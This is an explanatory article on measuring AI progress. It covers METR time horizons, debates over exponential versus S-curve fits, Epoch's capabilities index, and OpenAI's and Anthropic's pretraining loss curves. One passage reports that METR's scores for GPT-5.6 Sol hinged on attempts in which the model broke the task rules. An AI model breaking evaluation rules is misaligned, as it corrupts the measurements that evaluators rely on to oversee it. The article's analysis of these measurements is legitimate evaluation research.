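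METR also found a mistake in its own calculations. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. Most tasks were shorter than a strong model's time horizon, and a shallower curve drawn through its high scores on those tasks falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore lengthened the best models' 50% horizons, and generally shortened the 80% horizons of all models. METR corrected it in March 2026.

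By then METR clearly needed harder tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original ones had taken contractors eight hours or less. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart "might be obsolete soon." In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

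On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

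That is half the original doubling time of seven months, but it is not a further acceleration, since METR's January figures already showed a doubling time of 3.6 months or less since 2024. It also roughly matches the individual results. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at this rate, and about a year passed between that model's release and the November update.

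The longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates, and an error that grows with task length could distort the trend. Suppose a model's time horizon seems to rise from four hours to 40 within a year, but the week-long tasks were estimated at twice their true length. The true rise would be from four hours to 20, and the doubling time would be 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Growth would still be faster than the original trend, but much of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

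The results have nevertheless exceeded informed forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. If the present rate continues from 40 hours, models will reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

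### Other kinds of work

METR's main tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to benchmarks from other fields and found similar exponential trends but widely different time horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a horizon of hours in programming could have one of minutes in another field.

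These estimates are rougher than those for software. Where scores for single tasks or groups of tasks were available, METR could fit both the time horizon and the steepness of the curve. Many developers publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to find both, so in those cases METR assumed the curve was as steep as the average for its own tasks (β of about 0.6).

The assumption matters little when a model scores near 50%, but a lot when it scores much higher. If a model scored 90% on a benchmark made up entirely of one-hour tasks, its time horizon would be about 13 hours with β at 0.6, less than five hours with β at 1, and about 160 hours with β at 0.3. So these results are much more reliable as evidence that time horizons have grown in many fields than as estimates of the time horizon in any one field.

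METR also had to check that task length was related to difficulty. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, and a task has to become about 47 times as long for a model's success rate to fall from 80% to 50%. Some work is hard for reasons mostly unrelated to its length, and a time horizon is almost useless for measuring progress on it.

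### Context, messy work and reliability

The people METR times have never seen the code before and have no past conversations with colleagues to draw on, so they are more like freelancers on their first day than established employees. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and models did about as well as their time horizons predicted when the researchers used the contractors' times. So a task that counts as two hours on METR's scale could take an experienced employee between about 7 and 24 minutes.

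This greatly affects what a time horizon implies for jobs. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace a week of an employee's work has to compare the model with someone who already knows the business, but METR compares it with someone who doesn't.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether conditions changed during the work or resources were limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is fairly good evidence that messiness lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth, at least over the limited range tested. Even the messiest tasks had to be scorable by a program, and none required a model to work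 with other people, as most projects lasting months do.

Automatic scoring misses some failures. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised to use. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Company records suggest that such differences are large. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons projected from METR's chart at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work.

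A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, particularly if checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the task. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons and grew at a similar rate. The factor of five follows from the shape of the curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and with β at 0.6, raising the odds from even to 4 to 1 takes 2.3 halvings of task length, which makes the task about a fifth as long.

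The same calculation for 99% success divides the time horizon by about 200, so a model with a 12-hour horizon could complete only three- or four-minute tasks at that reliability. This extrapolates far beyond the tested part of the curve, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If an error makes one task in fifty impossible, no model can score 99%. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, since those two are so similar.

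### Tests of judgment

All these measurements depend on tasks with answers that a program can check. Developers can also train models most easily on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can test code or check a mathematical answer thousands of times an hour, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree. METR's original tasks therefore came from the kind of work where one would expect the fastest progress.

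The November 2026 update includes some tasks that require judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

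Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated their performance "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than METR's standard for adopting a design. If so, the best models can now produce a respectable proposal, but not yet one worth a researcher's time to carry out.

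Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, but said that understanding models' abilities fully would take much more work. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, which is reasonable given how developers train them. Models may do worse on these tasks because their judgment is improving more slowly than their programming, or because it is improving just as fast from a lower starting point, as Kwa and colleagues found for messy tasks.

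The November results can't establish whether AI's performance on judgment tasks is improving slowly, steadily or exponentially. There are few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends in it to remain difficult to establish. A time horizon is measured in minutes, so it can double, but the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit. Two ratings a year apart would therefore be consistent with any of the three rates of improvement.

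## Whether the task-length data fit an exponential or an S-curve

Time horizons are measured in units of time, so researchers can fit curves to them, and not all favour an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve to earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible but argued that the data support a coming plateau about as well.

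### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The two results differ partly because the researchers measured error differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true value counts as the same error at any length. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself, using a procedure that squares the errors. Suppose a curve predicts 2 minutes for a model that manages 4, and 80 minutes for a model that manages 160. METR's method counts the two errors equally, but the S-curve fit counts the second 1,600 times as much, because it is 40 times as large in minutes. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine the S-curve, and the results from 2019 to 2023 hardly affect it.

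Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two S-curves multiplied together | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) multiplied together | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials multiplied together | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it is also the only curve that the researchers fitted by minimising this error. It has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two, and the comparison uses the same 15 models as the fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that differences in fitting make the comparison unfair.

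The gaps between each curve and the data are probably better measured in doublings than in minutes, because the uncertainty in a time horizon grows with its length. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which means 2 to 8 minutes for a model measured at 4 minutes and 80 to 320 minutes for one measured at 160. A 20-minute gap for the newest model is well within that uncertainty, but gaps of that size decide which curve fits better when they are measured in minutes.

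METR objects to logistic fits because early data are compatible with almost any ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust a ceiling estimated from 15 points, and an equally good reason not to treat a close exponential fit as evidence that no ceiling is near. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of trajectory to METR's newer data, including one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Choosing between them requires either later measurements or a reason to expect growth to stop.

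### How several S-curves can look like an exponential

Ge and colleagues offer a reason. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability, which comes from pre-training and ordinary refinement, and the improvement from training it to reason:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the two γs are constants fitted to the data. For models without reasoning training, the reasoning term is zero. The two parts multiply because reasoning makes a strong base model much better but is of little use without one. The fit puts the inflection of base ability on November 21, 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the inflection of reasoning on June 6, 2026. If this is right, base models were already levelling off in 2025, but reasoning was improving so fast that overall progress still looked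 exponential.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three technologies arrive three years apart, and each eventually multiplies ability by 10 along an S-curve.

| Year | First | Second | Third | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 60 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 253 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 834 |
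| 12 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 990 |

Between years 2 and 10, the product grows by a factor of 3.3 to 5 every two years. With noisy measurements, that would look exponential. Over the next two years it grows by only 19%, because the third technology is nearly exhausted and there is no fourth. Someone looking at the last column in year 8 would have had little warning of the slowdown.

Ge and colleagues also prove a result for any number of equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. In their simplified version, every technology is already improving at the start, so growth is fastest before the first inflection and slows each time another technology levels off. With two technologies, the growth rate roughly halves when the first one flattens. In METR's data, by contrast, the doubling time has shortened since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this speed-up because reasoning starts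 contributing partway through, but a further speed-up would need something else to start contributing.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether breakthroughs will keep arriving. Extending METR's line assumes they will arrive about as often as before, while Ge and colleagues' forecast assumes no more will come. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge how likely that is. Their idea is hard to test in its general form, because anyone can add another S-curve whenever growth continues, but the versions with one or two S-curves can be tested against later models' results.

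### Comparing the ceiling with later models

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so task horizons from mid-2025 show roughly where the single S-curve would level off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 1 hour 32 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, at 1 hour 50 minutes. The inflection date falls between the two releases, when the curve would have been at about 100 minutes, so its ceiling would be about three and a half hours.

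Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' sample, passed that figure. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and added the result to its public record in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the S-curve paper. This result alone proves little, because the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is stronger evidence. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still above the adjusted ceiling. The best models of November 2026 can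 finish tasks of about a working week, a horizon more than seven times that ceiling. Measurement error could hardly explain a gap that large, so the single S-curve was almost certainly wrong.

The model with two S-curves is harder to rule out. It follows METR's original exponential until about July 3, 2026, and flattens afterwards, so only the most recent results can test it. In the model, reasoning is at half its ceiling in June 2026 and base ability is above half. Neither can more than double after that, so the horizon can at most quadruple. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 6.7 hours by early July 2026, which makes the upper limit about 27 hours. Ge and colleagues think base ability has already plateaued, so a ceiling of 13 or 14 hours would be closer to their forecast.

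Adjusting for the change of tasks raises those figures to about 42 and 21 hours. The 40-hour working week is about twice the likelier ceiling of 21 hours but just within the upper limit of 42. If METR's estimates of human times for its longest tasks are twice the true times, the model could still be right. The November results therefore count against a plateau in 2026, but less decisively than against the single S-curve.

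METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about when the curve was supposed to bend, but did not consider any of the resulting estimates robust. They depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model broke the rules. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). R&D World reports that discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The lowest estimate is slightly below Opus 4.6's and would suggest that growth had levelled off when predicted, while the highest would suggest that it had become faster than exponential.

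### What a constant doubling time means

METR's straight line assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for models by the same amount. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. They used item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human working time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so they found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the step from 30 to 300 minutes.

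Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For some of these models, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

If difficulty rises unevenly, a constant doubling time no longer means steady improvement. The following figures are invented and describe a hypothetical model family that gains one unit of ability every year.

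| Change in time horizon | Ability needed | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds to 3 minutes | 2 units | 24 months | 7.2 months |
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.5 units | 6 months | 1.8 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 2 units | 24 months | 7.2 months |

Someone who saw only the doubling times would conclude that progress suddenly sped up and then slowed, even though ability rose at the same rate throughout. If the doubling time had instead stayed at 7.2 months, ability would have risen only a quarter as fast during the middle stretch as before or after it.

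This matters less for METR's overall trend than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Each ability estimate uses a model's results across the whole set of tasks, so one flat stretch has little influence. METR's chart may therefore be better evidence that ability has risen steadily than that horizons have lengthened steadily in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

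Each additional unit of ability in this sense multiplies a model's odds of success on any given task by the same factor. At the average steepness of METR's curves, one doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the odds grow 2.8-fold in a year, which raises a 20% success rate on a task to 41%. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the odds grow 7.4-fold in a year and the success rate rises from 20% to 65%.

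Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does, so he would not accept odds as a measure of ability either. His objection applies to any claim that AI in general is improving exponentially, but not to the narrower finding that models are getting better at METR's tasks at a fairly regular rate.

The relationship between length and difficulty may change again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian had no data. Cotra expects difficulty to rise more slowly with length there. Short tasks are hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project often has parts that different people could do at the same time. A model that reliably completes the parts might need only good record-keeping to complete the whole project. If so, time horizons could soon grow faster than exponentially even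 if ability keeps rising at the same rate.

### How far the doubling time depends on the analysis

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on one or two attempts or on a guess. In a robustness check published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14% and changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 2.3-fold error in the horizons, the usual difference between two people, equals 1.2 doublings. It would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months at the recent pace, or eight at the original one.

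METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the 8-hour tasks would take an ordinary professional 16 hours, while the times for short tasks are right. A measured rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours would then be six doublings instead of five, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be 5.8 months.

Random errors in the task times probably have the opposite effect, making recent progress look faster than it was. Some of the tasks that METR lists as longest are likely to have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models more than those of older ones. A rough correction by METR cuts the best models' horizons by about 30%, although anything from no change to a 60% cut is possible.

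The estimates are also sensitive to results on very easy tasks, and better results can lower them. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon, as did the mistake METR corrected in March.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the treatment of human times. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, twice the largest change in ErnestScribbler's check. So the finding that the doubling time is robust applies to a given set of tasks.

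Changing the definition of a time horizon can have an even larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. On this definition, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Much of that difference could arise because, when a model's success rate falls with task length only slightly faster than people's does, a small improvement greatly increases the length at which the two rates are equal. Once the model is more reliable at every length, its horizon is infinite. This definition is useful for estimating when models will match people, but its doubling time isn't comparable with METR's.

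### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Even this faster growth was much slower than reaching 8 hours by August would have required, and METR first measured a model above 8 hours six months later.

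Forecasters in early 2026 mostly erred in the other direction. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's five hours, applied a rule of thumb of two doublings a year to get 20, and added a little in case the faster recent pace continued. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours and also worked out what simple extrapolations would have given her in January.

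| Basis of the forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ceiling implied by the single S-curve | about 3.5 hours |
| Doubling time for 2019–2025 (212 days) | 16 hours |
| Cotra's January median | 24 hours |
| Doubling time since 2024 (118 days) | 43 hours |
| Doubling time for 2025 alone (3.5 months) | 54 hours |
| Cotra's March guess | over 100 hours |

With METR's November result at about 40 hours, the extrapolations from recent growth look most accurate. Cotra had already written in March that the previous year's growth would probably have been a better guide than growth over the previous seven years. But this is only one year's result, and extrapolating from recent growth would fail badly in a year when growth slowed. METR's latest doubling time doesn't show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast.

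Cotra's March guess was probably too high mainly because its starting figure was too high. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in early February gives about 75 hours by late November. At the same rate, starting from the 7 hours 11 minutes that METR found without the public tasks gives about 45 hours, much closer to what METR later measured.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve for task length and had AI take over coding and AI research by 2027. A commenter on tdo's page pointed out that the curve reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so the curve was nearly two doublings too high, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is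 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

The scenario's forecast dates have moved in both directions. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. A later update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new tasks and newly tested models. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

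Forecasts of this kind can shift by years because they depend on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, that happens after 80 months. Yet the first three doublings take 10.8 months at 10% and 11.4 months at 5%, a difference of about 17 days. Kwa, in his note for METR, thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but he warns that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to this setting. Changing it can move the forecast arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

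## Capability indices, pretraining loss and the acceleration of 2024 to 2026

METR's time horizon depends on one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on a wider range of tests. When Todd described it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combined 37 benchmarks into one score.

### How the index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI uses item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each model gets an ability θ, and each benchmark gets a difficulty b and a steepness a. The model's expected score is

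score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The table gives an invented example in which a is 1 for both benchmarks.

| Model's ability | Score on easy benchmark (b = 0) | Score on hard benchmark (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

Even if nobody had run the weakest model on the hard benchmark or the strongest on the easy one, the middle model's scores on both would be enough to place all three on one scale. In practice, Epoch AI starts with the scores and uses a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce them.

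Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 23°C isn't 15% hotter than 20°C.

For the same reason, a straight line on the index does not by itself show whether progress is linear or exponential. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, by the formula above, the best model's odds of a right answer on any one benchmark grow exponentially, by the same factor every year. One could also define ability as 2^(score/10), which would rank all the models in the same order and predict the same test results, but would double every 8.6 months.

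A bend in the line is more informative because it compares progress at two times on one scale. It could still be misleading if points were easier to gain near the top of the scale than near the bottom, since steady improvement would then look like a speed-up.

### The speed-up of 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The others included a line with one bend, and separate lines for models with and without reasoning training.

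Flexible curves nearly always pass close to the data used to fit them, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than the comparison by Ge and colleagues, who scored their S-curve on the same 15 models they had fitted it to.

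Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. For the time horizon, a straight line already means exponential growth in minutes, so acceleration there means the doubling time became shorter.

Several upward-bending curves fit the data about as well as the pair of lines. Forecasts depend on which shape is right, because two lines imply that progress changed speed once, while a curve such as a hyperbola implies that it will keep getting faster. Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up, but not which shape it followed.

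WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check.

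The date of the change is slightly uncertain. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the ECI slope became 90% steeper in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The gap could result from fitting two connected trend lines to data that contain a jump. If the true slope rose from 6 points a year to 14 in September and scores also jumped by 3.3 points, the later trend line, extended backwards, would meet the earlier one in April. Individual scores are too imprecise to settle the date. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, also from September 2024, a score of 136.6 with a 90% interval from 133 to 138, which covers about four months of progress at the new rate.

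### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI released evidence that doesn't involve benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. They would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

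OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a text gives

log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "chocolate" had a probability of 10%, it adds 2.30 to the sum, and if it had 20%, it adds 1.61. Better prediction gives a lower number.

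GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 gave the right token about 37% on average, GPT-4 about 40% and the model at 0.76 about 47%. (These are geometric means.)

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to log-perplexity figures covering 13 models tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. They left out the newest model, which OpenAI had not released. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR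 suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend.

The size of the improvement depends on how much of the loss is irreducible. If the irreducible loss were 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove 37% of the reducible loss. If it were 0.2, the same change would remove 21%. So a straight line in log-perplexity doesn't prove that progress is linear, and neither does a straight line on ECI.

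Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. But forecasting what models will be able to do at a given loss is much harder than forecasting the loss itself. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

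### Why the loss began to fall faster

AI may have made OpenAI's research faster. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that he expects AI to contribute to them. The data also make Mowshowitz more confident that progress is accelerating. The curve is consistent with AI having sped up the research, but it would look the same if people had done all the work.

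Another explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, so it could apply a backlog of ordinary improvements and use computing power that had built up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

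The figures support gw. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most of the fall before 2026 came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the three and a half years since GPT-4, which is roughly twice the rate before the bend, not seven times. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the nearly flat loss between 2023 and 2025.

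If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once the old ideas and spare computing power run out. If AI is speeding up research, the steep fall could continue or get steeper. The data after the bend cover only about nine months, which is too short to distinguish between the two explanations.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data. He also worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o.

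A new tokenizer can change a model's loss per token even if the model predicts text equally well. Suppose a model's total loss on a 100-token passage is 90, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 95 tokens and the total loss stays at 90, the loss per token rises to about 0.95. Without a correction, a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have looked like no improvement. That might explain part of the flat stretch, but not the steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

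Anthropic's data make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact, because a fault in OpenAI's small set of code would not affect Anthropic's results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to METR's reading in Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

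METR thinks the bend may be weaker at Anthropic partly because its pretraining loss had kept falling before 2026. This fits with OpenAI having had an unusual backlog, since Anthropic never stalled and had less to catch up on. So a backlog probably explains much of OpenAI's sharp bend, while something else, possibly AI-assisted research, made loss fall faster at both companies.

Anthropic's curve is steepest at the end. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curve in a rare move, revealing three generations of powerful internal models") describes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

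According to the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Anthropic's progress in 2026 therefore seems to owe more to better methods and data than to very large training runs.

### What loss leaves out

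A model's pretraining loss doesn't change when developers later train it with reinforcement learning. Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show how much this matters, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The scores are on Anthropic's version of ECI, which uses public benchmarks and some internal ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
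| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, meaning they predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. That is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made without reasoning training, has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

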